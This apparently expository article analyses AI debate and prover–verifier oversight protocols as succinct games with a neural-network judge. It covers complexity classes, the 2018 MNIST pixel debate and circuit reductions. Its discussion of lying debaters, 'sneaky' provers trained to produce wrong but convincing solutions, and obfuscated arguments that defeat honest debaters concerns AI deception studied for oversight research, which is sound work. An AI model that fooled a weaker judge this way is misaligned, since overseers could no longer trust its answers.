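# Debate and prover–verifier games as succinct games with a neural network as judge

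## Games, judges and complexity classes: the background

Debate and prover–verifier games are two methods for supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor could not do or check alone. In both, AI systems write messages about a question, and a judge that may be much weaker than they are returns a verdict or a score. Developers train the systems on that score, so the exchange is a game in which the messages are the moves and the judge's verdict determines the payoffs. If the judge is a neural network, the game is what complexity theorists call a succinct game, in which a small program can compute any payoff but the full table of payoffs is too large to write out. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, is very useful for analyzing such games, but applying it requires some vocabulary from both game theory and complexity theory.

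### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the basic game in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the transcript and names a winner. Each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

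*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One system writes a large change to a codebase and a second system reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns a wrong value on a particular input. The coder traces the function through that input and defends the value. The reviewer then disputes one step of the trace, claiming that a library function behaves differently than the coder says. The coder cites the documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production environment runs another version of the library. A person can quickly check which version is running without understanding the rest of the code.

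Irving and colleagues envisioned human judges, but because human time is expensive, they suggested training a model to predict the human's verdicts and letting it judge most debates. In their small experiment, the judge was a trained image classifier. Two agents competed by revealing pixels of a handwritten digit, and the classifier saw only those pixels. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

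### Prover–verifier games

In a prover–verifier game the judge, called the verifier, usually learns as well. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced these games for yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns a reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns one whenever the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is true. The aim is a verifier that is both *complete*, meaning that some prover can always convince it when the true answer is yes, and *sound*, meaning that no prover can convince it when the true answer is no.

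In an experiment by Anil and colleagues, a verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send a pair of coordinates, and the verifier learned to look at the patch there. If the image contains a plus, the prover sends its position and the verifier accepts. If it doesn't, the prover sends the position of the most plus-like patch it can find, and the verifier rejects.

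*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the game to language models. The prover wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for correct, convincing solutions, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong, convincing ones. A smaller model learned to score both kinds. Other versions use several provers. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) defines a general form in which debate is the case of two provers competing before one verifier.

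A prover and a learning verifier are only partly opponents, since both are rewarded when the verifier correctly answers "yes", so it matters which one commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem instance, and the prover then adapts, the verifier's best strategy is complete and sound, provided such a strategy exists. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information about the answer. Hammond and Adam-Day found that the verifier-first result fails without the restrictions that Anil and colleagues place on the players' strategies. Once training ends and the verifier's weights stop changing, the verifier is a judge in the same sense as the judge of a debate.

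### Zero-sum games and their value

A debate between two agents is a *zero-sum* game, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. In the simplest such games, both players move once, at the same time. Karlin and Peres (2015) describe a betting game of this kind in *Game Theory, Alive*. A Hider puts either one coin in his left hand or two coins in his right, and a Chooser picks a hand and keeps what is in it. The table gives the Chooser's winnings, which are also the Hider's losses.

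| | Hider: one coin, left | Hider: two coins, right |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooser: left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Chooser: right** | 0 | 2 |

A *pure strategy* is a definite choice, here of a row or a column. If both players must use pure strategies, the Chooser cannot guarantee herself anything, because either hand may be empty. The Hider can only guarantee losing no more than 1, by always using the left hand. The outcome between 0 and 1 depends on who guesses better.

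A *mixed strategy*, a probability distribution over pure strategies, closes that interval. Suppose the Hider uses his left hand with probability $y$. Picking left then earns the Chooser $y$ on average, and picking right earns $2(1-y)$. The Hider minimizes the larger of these by making them equal, at $y = 2/3$. His expected loss is then 2/3 whatever she does. Similarly, the Chooser can guarantee an expected gain of 2/3 by picking left with probability 2/3, so 2/3 is the *value* of the game.

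Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value in this sense. Write $A$ for the table of payoffs to the row player, and $x$ and $y$ for the two players' mixed strategies, as lists of probabilities. The expected payoff is $x^{T}Ay$, and the *minimax theorem* states that

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{T}Ay \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^{T}Ay .$$

The left side is the highest payoff the row player can guarantee herself if the column player knows her strategy, and the right side is the lowest payoff he can hold her to if she knows his. Optimal strategies are also *best responses* to each other, meaning that neither player could do better against the other's strategy.

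Finding the value is easy when the table is written out in full. Etessami (2026), in *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem*, writes the task as a linear program that finds the largest $v$ for which some list of probabilities $x$ earns at least $v$ against every column. The program has one unknown for each row and one constraint for each column, and standard algorithms solve it efficiently relative to the size of the table.

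### Games played over several turns

Most debates last more than one move, so a pure strategy has to be a complete plan that fixes a reply to every situation the player might face. If the first debater has ten possible openings and the second has ten possible replies to each, the second debater has $10^{10}$ plans. Farina (2024), in *Foundations of Extensive-Form Games*, notes that the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game tree, and counts 27 plans for one player and 64 for the other in a poker game with three cards and a single round of betting. Real debates, where each move is a paragraph of text, have far too many plans to list in a table.

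A game has *perfect information* if every player sees all earlier moves before moving. Chess and Go have perfect information, as does a debate in which the agents take turns on a shared transcript. Poker does not, because the opponent's cards stay hidden. Simultaneous moves also count as hidden moves. Strass (2026), in *Games with Missing Information*, models a penalty kick by letting the goalkeeper move first and the kicker move second without having seen which way the keeper jumped. Likewise, a debate lacks perfect information if the two debaters write their answers at the same time.

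In a finite zero-sum game with perfect information, both players have optimal pure strategies, and one can find them by working backwards from the last move. When some moves are hidden, this method fails because a player may not know which position it is in. Bluffing can then be worthwhile, and optimal play may require randomness.

*Perfect recall* is a weaker condition than perfect information. A player has perfect recall if it remembers everything it has seen and done, even if other moves are hidden from it. A careful poker player has perfect recall without perfect information. A language model lacks perfect recall if its first answer has dropped out of its context by the time it answers a second question. (The term is unrelated to "recall" in machine learning, the share of positive cases that a classifier finds.) By Kuhn's theorem, a player with perfect recall loses nothing by randomising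 afresh at each turn instead of drawing one complete plan at the start. This is convenient for language models, which randomise afresh when they sample a message at each turn.

### Complexity classes

Complexity theory mostly deals with yes-or-no problems, such as whether a given number is prime. Let $n$ be the length of the input. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. It runs in *exponential time* if the bound is 2 raised to such a power. Theorists consider an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, and they group problems into classes by the resources that are enough to solve them.

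| Class | What its problems have in common | Sample problem |
|---|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time suffices to find the answer | Is this number prime? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that one can check in polynomial time | Can one colour the nodes of this network with three colours so that no two linked nodes match? |
| $\Sigma_2$P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | "Yes" means that there is a $y$ such that for all $z$ a polynomial-time check succeeds | Is there a circuit with at most $k$ gates that computes the same function as this one? |
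| PSPACE | A polynomial amount of memory suffices, however long the computation takes | Is this quantified Boolean formula true? |
| EXP | Exponential time suffices to find the answer | Does this program halt within $N$ steps, with $N$ in binary? |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that one can check in exponential time | Can tiles of these types fill an $N$ by $N$ square with all edges matching, given the first tile and $N$ in binary? |

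The circuit problem can be seen as a game in which one player proposes a smaller circuit $y$ and the other looks for an input $z$ on which it disagrees with the original. Quantified Boolean formulas extend the game to one turn per variable. The question is whether there is a value of $x_1$ such that for every value of $x_2$ there is a value of $x_3$, and so on, that makes the formula true. An algorithm can try all the combinations one at a time, reusing the same small amount of memory, so the problem is in PSPACE even though the search may take exponentially long.

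The last two problems are hard because the numbers in their inputs are written in binary. Thirty binary digits can express a number of about a billion, so a very short input can describe a very long computation or a very large square.

Each class in the table contains the ones above it. Theorists have proved that P differs from EXP and that NP differs from NEXP, but no one has proved that any two neighbouring classes in the table differ.

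Complexity theorists compare the difficulty of problems using *reductions*. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an efficient translation that turns each input of A into an input of B with the same answer. For instance, the colouring problem reduces to the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. The formula has a variable for each node and colour, meaning "this node has this colour", and requires that every node has at least one colour and that no two linked nodes share one. Some assignment satisfies the formula exactly when a colouring exists. An efficient algorithm for the formula problem would therefore also solve the colouring problem efficiently, so the formula problem is at least as hard as colouring.

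A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* for the class if it is also in the class. (This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness of a verifier.) The sample problems for NP, PSPACE, EXP and NEXP are all complete for their classes. Because P and EXP are known to differ, an EXP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. The same conclusion for a PSPACE-hard problem depends on the widely believed but unproved assumption that P and PSPACE differ. Both conclusions concern the worst inputs, and an algorithm may still do well on most inputs of practical interest.

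### Deciding power and the cost of play

Complexity results about games answer two different questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

A protocol's *deciding power* is the set of yes-or-no problems for which a designer, free to choose any polynomial-time judge, can arrange the game so that its winner shows the correct answer when both players play optimally. Hammond and Adam-Day compare protocols by deciding power, with a single message from one prover to a verifier giving NP and debate over many rounds giving PSPACE. For example, Irving and colleagues observe that two strong agents can settle whether a Go position is a win for the first player by playing it out. A judge who knows only the rules can then count the score. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) extends the observation to two-player zero-sum games in general, treating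 each as a debate about who wins it.

Suppose instead that the judge is given, and the task is to compute the value of the resulting game or a strategy that achieves it. The *complexity of play* is the amount of computation this takes, as a function of the size of the judge and the length of the game. A larger complexity class means more deciding power, because a weak judge can then settle difficult questions, but it also means that play requires more computation.

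One theorem often establishes both what a game can decide and how hard it is to work out who wins. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, turns a quantified Boolean formula into a game in which one player sets the "there is" variables, the other sets the "for all" variables, and a referee evaluates the finished formula. The formula is true exactly when the first player has a winning strategy. Two players with unlimited computing power and a referee with modest power can therefore settle any such formula and, through reductions, any problem in PSPACE. It also follows that working out who wins, given the formula, is PSPACE-hard. More generally, a proof that a protocol decides a problem shows how to turn each input into a game whose winner depends on the answer. If that translation is efficient, it is a reduction, so computing the winner must be at least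 as hard as the original problem.

What a game can decide and how hard it is to play optimally are still separate questions in many cases. If the judge always names the first player as winner, optimal play takes no computation, but the game cannot decide any nontrivial problem. The more troubling case is a protocol that can decide hard problems in theory but that real debaters cannot play well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. In some debates, a dishonest agent can, with little computation, break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that its honest opponent would have to solve an intractable problem to find the flaw. A debater with unlimited computation would find the winning reply, so the theorem about deciding power still holds, but a trained debater may lose. Irving and colleagues call their own complexity results "analogies only",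 since they do not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE.

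## Turning an oversight protocol into a succinct game

Complexity results apply to a debate only once its rules are exact. One has to fix what the players can write, what each of them sees, and how the judge's output becomes a reward. The model used here has seven parts:

- a *question* $q$, which is a string of at most $n$ tokens;
- a finite *token alphabet* $\Sigma$;
- a *message length* $\ell$, with a blank token to fill out shorter messages;
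- an *order of moves*, which names the player who writes each of the $T$ messages;
- a *viewing rule*, which lists the earlier messages that the writer of each message can see;
- a *judge network* $J$, which reads the question and the transcript and returns a score;
- a *payoff rule*, which turns the score into a reward for each player.

Suppose the score $s$ is the judge's probability that the first of two debaters is right. A simple payoff rule gives the first debater $2s-1$ and the second $1-2s$, so the game is zero-sum and payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

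There are $|\Sigma|^{T\ell}$ possible transcripts. With an alphabet of 50,000 tokens and messages of 100 tokens, a player can choose from about $10^{470}$ messages, and a payoff table for two simultaneous messages would have about $10^{940}$ entries. The judge can compute any entry in one run, which makes the game succinct in the sense of Rubinstein (2016), *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*.

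Published versions of debate differ mostly in the order of moves and in who sees which messages. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), both debaters write at once in every round and see all earlier rounds. Taking turns is a special case in which the debaters alternate in sending empty messages. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, the debaters choose their answers simultaneously and then take turns arguing in full view of each other. Hammond and Adam-Day use a more general scheme in which agents communicate over channels and see only the ones they belong to. A verifier can then question one prover about part of a program and check the reply with a second prover who has not seen the exchange.

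The model is closest to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition of a debate game. In their definition, a question is drawn from a probability distribution, the first debater claims that the answer is yes or no, the two debaters exchange messages, and a verifier returns a number between −1 and 1. One debater receives that number and the other receives its negative. Their verifier is a polynomial-time algorithm that can consult human judgement, and they suggest that in practice it might be a set of prompts and scaffolding for a language model. The model here replaces this verifier with a neural network.

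The question is drawn at random, so the payoff of two strategies is an average over all questions, and computing it exactly could mean adding up exponentially many terms. It is simpler to treat the choice of question as a move by chance, a player with a fixed random strategy, and to let the judge compute the payoff for one question at a time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* points out that the same approach covers a judge that interjects during the debate.

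The protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose ends with an unusual step. It runs the first debater again without the context of the debate and bases the final reward on the output. In the model, this is an extra message whose writer sees almost nothing of what came before, not even its own earlier messages. The first debater therefore lacks perfect recall, even though every other part of the debate is public.

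### A worked example: the MNIST debate of 2018

The pixel experiment by Irving and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, but it is small enough to describe in full. The question is an image from the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. Each debater claims a digit, then the two take turns revealing one nonzero pixel at a time, up to a total of four or six.

The judge is a small convolutional network. It takes one grid marking the revealed pixels and another holding their values, and returns a score for each of the ten digits. The debater whose digit has the higher score wins, and the other eight scores don't affect the result. In terms of the model, the nonzero pixels are the alphabet, a message is one token long, $T$ is 4 or 6, and the debaters have perfect information. They cannot lie about a pixel, because the protocol fills in its value.

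Irving and colleagues trained the judge on random selections of nonzero pixels and froze it before the debates. They argued that training it together with the debaters would have made a bad test, because this would require knowing the truth during the game, and debate is supposed to work without that knowledge.

An MNIST image has about 150 nonzero pixels on average. If the debaters never repeat a pixel, such an image allows 150 × 149 × 148 × 147, or about 490 million, different plays of the four-pixel game and about $10^{13}$ of the six-pixel game. The judge's input shows which pixels were revealed but not their order, so there are about 20 million different inputs in the four-pixel game and 14 billion in the six-pixel game.

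Irving and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search instead of computing all these payoffs. The search samples possible continuations of the game and concentrates on moves that have done well so far. They sampled 10,000 continuations per move and used the judge to score the end of each, so a six-pixel game took about 60,000 evaluations of the judge.

Each game had one honest debater and one liar. The experimenters tried two payoff rules with the same judge. Under *precommitment*, the liar had to name a false digit before the first move. The experimenters ran a separate game for each of the nine false digits, and the liar won the image if any of the nine lies succeeded. Without precommitment, the liar won if the judge gave its highest score to any wrong digit, so it could switch between false digits during the game. The table shows how often the honest debater won.

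| Pixels | First to move | Without precommitment | With precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Mean | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Mean | 74.4% | 88.9% |

For comparison, the judge's accuracy was 48.2% on four random pixels and 59.4% on six. Most of the improvement in the four-pixel game disappears without precommitment, so the payoff rule mattered about as much as the debate itself. With precommitment, one can determine the winner from the two claims and the judge's scores, whereas without it one has to know the true digit.

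The honest debater did better in all four settings when the liar moved first. Irving and colleagues explain this by strategy stealing. If the first player had a winning strategy, the second player could adopt it by ignoring the opponent's latest move. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* proves a similar result for a generalisation of the pixel game in which debaters reveal numerical features of the world. In that game, a debater who moves second can shift the judge's final belief at least as far towards its own side as it could by moving first. Under the paper's rules, the first speaker is therefore chosen at random.

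Successful lies were concentrated on a few digits. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. An honest debater could have refuted an "8" by pointing to a black pixel where an 8 would be white, but the rules did not allow that move. Changing the set of allowed moves might therefore have helped as much as improving the judge.

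These percentages estimate the results of optimal play, and the search adds noise. Taking the liar's best result from nine noisy games biases the estimate in the liar's favour, so Irving and colleagues averaged three runs for each lie. Without averaging, the honest debater's success rate with precommitment falls to 87.7% for six pixels and 83.8% for four.

### Circuit games and the size of a strategy

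Complexity theorists usually describe succinct games with Boolean circuits, which compute output bits from input bits using AND, OR and NOT gates. *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games* (Schoenebeck and Vadhan, 2012) defines a *circuit game* as one in which each player $i$ chooses a string of $k_i$ bits, and a circuit for each player takes all the strings as input and outputs that player's payoff as a ratio of two integers. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor showed in 1995 that computing the value of a two-player zero-sum circuit game is EXP-complete.

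The format suits games with many players as well as games with many moves. Written out in full, a game with $n$ players and two options each needs $n2^n$ payoffs. *Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) studies circuit games in which the number of players grows but each player has a fixed number of actions. The paper shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether the players can choose actions so that nobody's action is strictly the worst available reply to the others. Debate has two players and an enormous number of messages, so this result does not apply to it directly. But one of the paper's reasons for using circuits also applies to debate. If the input were a full payoff table, a problem could look hard merely because the table takes exponentially long to read.

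A debate in which the two sides each write one message at the same time is already a circuit game. A strategy is a single message, and 100 tokens from an alphabet of 50,000 fit into about 1,600 bits. In a debate with several turns, a strategy is a complete plan of replies, which is much larger.

In the four-pixel MNIST game, a move takes eight bits to write down, but a plan for the second debater takes about 160,000. The plan has to fix a reply to each of 150 openings. After each opening and reply, the opponent has 148 possible next moves, so the plan must also cover 22,200 later positions, with 147 choices at each. That makes about $10^{48{,}440}$ possible plans. If messages are paragraphs, the length of a plan is exponential in the length of a message.

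The judge in a debate with several turns takes a transcript as input, which is a single path through the game tree. The circuits in Schoenebeck and Vadhan's circuit games take whole strategies as inputs, so the debate is not a circuit game in their sense. Theorems about circuit games therefore do not automatically hold for these debates, and proofs about them have to work with the tree.

Restricting strategies to those that a network of a given size can carry out recovers a circuit game. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition permits this, since its strategy sets can be language models of a given architecture and size. A strategy is then a list of $W$ weights with $b$ bits each, and the payoff circuit runs both debaters on the question and then the judge on their transcript. The circuit's size is polynomial in the sizes of the three networks and the length of the debate.

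However, restricting the strategies changes the game. A debater too small to tell two positions apart has to respond to both the same way, as if the difference were hidden from it. Irving and colleagues note that limited capacity can make a game with perfect information act like one with imperfect information. Working backwards from the last move may then produce a plan that no available network can follow. The game still has a value, because there are finitely many networks and a player can choose among them at random.

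### Translating between networks and circuits

Results about circuits are relevant to neural judges because circuits and neural networks can simulate each other with polynomial overhead. Most networks contain units that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and then apply a function such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. A network of these units can simulate a circuit because, when their inputs are bits, the units can reproduce all three kinds of gate exactly.

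| Gate | Network formula | (0,0) | (0,1) or (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ AND $b$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $a$ OR $b$ | $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

NOT $a$ is $1-a$, which needs no unit of its own because the next weighted sum can include it. For example, a test of whether two bits differ can start from their AND, $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, and their OR, $d = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$. The bits differ if $d$ is 1 and $c$ is 0, so the answer is $\mathrm{ReLU}(d + (1-c) - 1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c)$. The whole test takes three units in two layers.

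Suppose the circuit has $g$ gates, $n$ input bits and depth $h$, where $h$ is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The network needs one unit per AND or OR gate, plus units that carry bits forward to later layers, which works because $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) = a$ for any bit $a$. No layer needs more than $g+n$ units, so the network has at most $h(g+n)$ units. Its weights are small whole numbers and its arithmetic is exact.

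The formulas require every input to be exactly 0 or 1. Text satisfies this condition because we can represent each token as a block of bits with a single 1. Anil and colleagues also allow the prover to send a vector of real numbers, which need not satisfy it. If the prover sends $a = 1/2$, the formulas give 1 for "$a$ OR $a$" and 0 for "$a$ AND $a$", though the two are always equal when $a$ is a bit. A judge with continuous inputs would have to round them first, or the players could win by sending values that represent neither 0 nor 1.

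For the other direction, take a judge with $W$ weights that reads $L$ tokens and stores each number in $b$ bits. Adding or comparing two $b$-bit numbers takes $O(b)$ gates, and multiplying them takes $O(b^2)$. Applying the weights at every position takes at most about $WL$ multiplications. In a transformer, the attention layers also compare every pair of positions, which adds a number of multiplications proportional to $L^2$ times the total width of those layers. $O(WL^2b^2)$ gates are therefore enough for all the additions and multiplications. Exponentials and divisions have circuits of size polynomial in $b$, so the whole circuit has size polynomial in $W$, $L$ and $b$.

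For a judge with a billion weights, 10,000 tokens of context and 16-bit numbers, the circuit would have roughly $10^{16}$ gates, far fewer than the $10^{470}$ messages available to each player. The circuit also has to reproduce the network's rounding, including the order in which it adds numbers, since a different order can give a slightly different score. The network must use fixed precision because a single weight with unlimited precision could store an unlimited amount of information, which no finite circuit could reproduce in general.

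Both translations run in polynomial time and leave the payoff of every transcript unchanged, so the value and the optimal strategies stay the same. An algorithm that solves every game with a circuit as judge can therefore also solve every game with a network as judge. Conversely, if no efficient algorithm exists for all circuit judges, none exists for all network judges. This conclusion assumes that the networks can become deeper as the circuits do, but real judges with a fixed number of layers cannot.

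The hardness result also concerns networks whose weights someone has set by hand to imitate a circuit. Training may never produce such a network, so the problem may be hard only for judges that no developer would end up with.

### Three meanings of "the judge"

Whether a theorem applies to a particular judge also depends on what varies as the problem grows. Papers on debate and succinct games use at least three conventions for this.

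| Convention | What the solver receives | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Judge as input | The judge's weights, the question and the rules | The judge and the question |
| Fixed judge | The question and the rules | The question only |
| Non-uniform judge | The question, the rules and the judge for that question size | The question, with a separate judge for each size |

Circuit games treat the judge as input. This is the right convention for someone who wants a general method for solving debates with any judge network. If such games are hard, some judges are hard to play against, but a given judge may be easy. If the game is hard for one fixed judge, however, the problem with the judge as input is at least as hard, because that judge is one of the possible inputs.

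A company that trains one judge and uses it for thousands of questions has a fixed judge. Irving and colleagues also fix the judge in their PSPACE theorem, choosing for each problem in PSPACE one polynomial-time judge that handles questions of every length. A real network with a limited context window accepts only finitely many questions, so a program that stored all the answers in advance would solve the game in constant time. A meaningful result therefore requires letting the context grow while the weights stay the same.

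A non-uniform judge can be different for every question size, with no single algorithm required to produce the whole family. For example, Anil and colleagues suggest letting the verifiers be Boolean circuits up to some maximum size. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) gives another example. It starts from one function $f$ on strings of $n$ bits, known to both provers and the verifier, and studies how few queries a verifier needs to determine $f(x)$ when one prover argues for 0 and the other for 1. The verifier can be designed for that particular $f$ and $n$.

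This freedom makes non-uniform judges powerful. If the answer to a question depends only on the question's length, a separate judge for each length can have the right answer built in, even if no algorithm could compute the answers for all lengths. A claim about what debate can decide with non-uniform judges may therefore depend partly on information built into the judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mix the conventions, using one verifier for all input lengths but a separate set of debater strategies for each.

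### Payoffs in prover–verifier games

In a debate with a trained judge, the payoff circuit consists of the judge and a little arithmetic. Prover–verifier games are more complicated because a verifier that is still learning is also a player, and its payoff depends on whether its verdict is correct.

Anil and colleagues define both payoffs as losses, which the players try to minimize. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier answers "yes" after reading the question and the prover's message. The prover's loss is $-\log p$, whatever the true answer is. The verifier's loss is $-\log p$ if the true answer is yes and $-\log(1-p)$ if it is no.

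| True answer | $p$ | Prover's loss | Verifier's loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Yes | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| No | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| No | 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 2.41 |

Even when the true answer is no and the players want opposite things, the sum of their losses changes with $p$, so the game is not zero-sum. The minimax theorem therefore does not apply, and the game need not have a single value. Hammond and Adam-Day's general definition of prover–verifier games also allows games that are not zero-sum. It requires only that the objectives are not fully aligned, so that some change of strategies helps a verifier without helping a prover.

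When the verifier is a player, its move is a full set of network weights, and it must choose them before it knows the question. Otherwise it could pick a network that always gives the right answer to that question and ignores the prover. Anil and colleagues call this the "trivial verifier" problem. They compare eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits first and when the players learn the question, and four of them fail because of it. Even when the players commit simultaneously and learn the question afterwards, ignoring the prover can be an equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

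The prover's loss does not depend on the true answer, so a verifier with frozen weights is enough to compute it, and the game becomes a one-player search for the most convincing message. Computing the verifier's loss requires the true answer, so it is possible only for questions whose answers are known.

Kirchner and colleagues use the true answer for both players. The verifier earns more the better its scores separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. For the prover, what counts first is whether a solution fits its role, helpful or sneaky. Their theory requires that any solution that fits the role earns more than any that doesn't, and that among those that fit, a higher score from the verifier earns more. They tried three versions in practice:

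- In the *correctness-gated* version, a solution that fits the role earns the verifier's score. Any other solution earns −2, which is below practically all the scores.
- In the *signed relative* version, they first subtract the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution above the average earns the difference if it fits the role and loses the difference if it doesn't. All others earn −1, even correct solutions by a helpful prover.
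- In the *goodharting* version, the prover earns the verifier's score and nothing else. This breaks the requirements of the theory, because an incorrect solution can earn as much as a correct one.

A payoff circuit for the signed relative version would have to read the entire batch rather than a single transcript, because the other solutions in the batch affect the average. Of the three versions, only the goodharting one works without the true answer.

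The true answer is easy to supply for school mathematics, where Kirchner and colleagues use a program to compare a solution's final answer with the known one. For any such question, one can build the known answer into the payoff circuit, which stays small. But scalable oversight is meant for questions that nobody can answer yet. The payoffs for those questions are still well defined, but no one can write down the circuit that computes them. A debate judge can still return a verdict, though it may be wrong.

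Hammond and Adam-Day define payoffs by the worst case over all questions, which creates another difficulty. Let $e_{\text{yes}}$ be the verifier's highest probability of error on any question whose true answer is yes, and $e_{\text{no}}$ the same for no. In their main protocol with one prover and one verifier, the losses are

$$\text{verifier: } e_{\text{yes}} + e_{\text{no}}, \qquad \text{prover: } e_{\text{yes}} - e_{\text{no}} .$$

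Both players want to reduce errors on questions whose answer is yes, and they are opposed on the rest. However, computing either loss requires finding the question on which the verifier does worst, out of exponentially many. Even with all the true answers available, there is no obvious small circuit for this, so the game is no longer clearly succinct.

Hammond and Adam-Day also describe a version that avoids the maximum by adding a third player. This adversary picks one question whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no, and earns more when the verifier is more likely to get them wrong. The payoffs then depend on only two questions at a time. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that this game has the same equilibria for the prover and verifier as the original, provided that the verifier commits first, the prover second and the adversary last. This version also needs the true answers, because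 the adversary has to know which questions to choose from.

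## One simultaneous exchange: the cost of computing the value

In the simplest form of debate, each side submits one text without seeing the other's, and the judge scores the pair. Let $J(a,b)$ be the score when the first debater submits $a$ and the second submits $b$. Suppose for now that the score is 1 if the first debater wins and 0 if the second does. The value $v$ is then the first debater's chance of winning when both play optimally. In the problem of computing $v$, the judge is part of the input.

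How hard it is to compute the game's value depends on how accurate the answer has to be. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* (Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2008) analyses three kinds of accuracy for games whose payoffs come from a Boolean circuit.

| Accuracy required | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Exact value | EXP-complete |
| Additive error, such as ±0.05 | Complete for promise-$S_2$P, a class inside the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
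| Multiplicative error, such as ±5% of the value | $\Pi_2$P-hard, and in PSPACE |

$\Pi_2$P consists of the complements of $\Sigma_2$P problems. The answer to a $\Pi_2$P problem is "yes" exactly when, for every $y$, there is a $z$ such that a polynomial-time check succeeds.

### The exact value

An algorithm can compute the exact value in exponential time by writing out the exponentially large payoff table and solving a linear program. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor proved both this upper bound and EXP-hardness, and Fortnow and colleagues give a new proof of the hardness.

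Their proof starts from a circuit of AND and OR gates with fixed input bits, and asks whether its output is 1. Call each input and each gate's output a wire, and let $m$ be the number of wires. In the corresponding game, the first debater names a wire and claims a bit for it, while the second debater names a consistency check. The first debater gains or loses 1 if the check concerns its claim, and gets 0 otherwise. The checks are:

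- For any two wires $u$ and $v$, the first debater loses 1 if it named $u$ and gains 1 if it named $v$. To avoid an average loss on these checks, it must name all wires equally often.
- For each input wire, it loses 1 for claiming the wrong bit. For the output wire, it loses 1 for claiming 0.
- For a gate $w = u$ OR $v$, it loses 1 for claiming $w=1$ and gains 1 for claiming $u=1$ or $v=1$.
- For a gate $w = u$ AND $v$, there are two checks. Both cost it 1 for claiming $w=1$. One pays it 1 for claiming $u=1$, and the other pays it 1 for claiming $v=1$.

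If the circuit outputs 1, the first debater can name a random wire and claim its true bit, and its average payoff is then at least 0 against every check. If the circuit outputs 0, every strategy loses on average against some check. The value of the game is therefore at least 0 exactly when the circuit outputs 1. Suppose, for example, that the circuit is a single AND gate $w$ with inputs $u=1$ and $v=0$. To avoid losing on average against any check other than the gate's check on $v$, the first debater must name each wire a third of the time, never claim $v=1$ and never claim $w=0$. It therefore claims $w=1$ a third of the time, and loses 1/3 on average against the gate's check on $v$.

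So far the game is only as large as the circuit. The proof of EXP-hardness uses an exponentially large circuit described by a short program that returns the type and inputs of any gate. Evaluating circuits described this way is EXP-complete. Each wire's name is still short, so both debaters send short messages, and a small judge can compute the payoff by looking up the gate being checked.

However, the value can be extremely close to 0 when the output is 0. If the first debater accepts a small average loss on every check, it can claim 1 slightly too often for wires that carry 0. An OR gate adds the errors of its two inputs, so the error can double at every layer, and an exponentially large circuit may have exponentially many layers. Schoenebeck and Vadhan point out that both known reductions need the value to within a doubly exponentially small error, such as $1/2^{2^n}$. So a single exchange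 can in principle decide every problem in EXP, but nobody could tell which side was ahead by running the debate.

### Approximate values and the class $S_2$P

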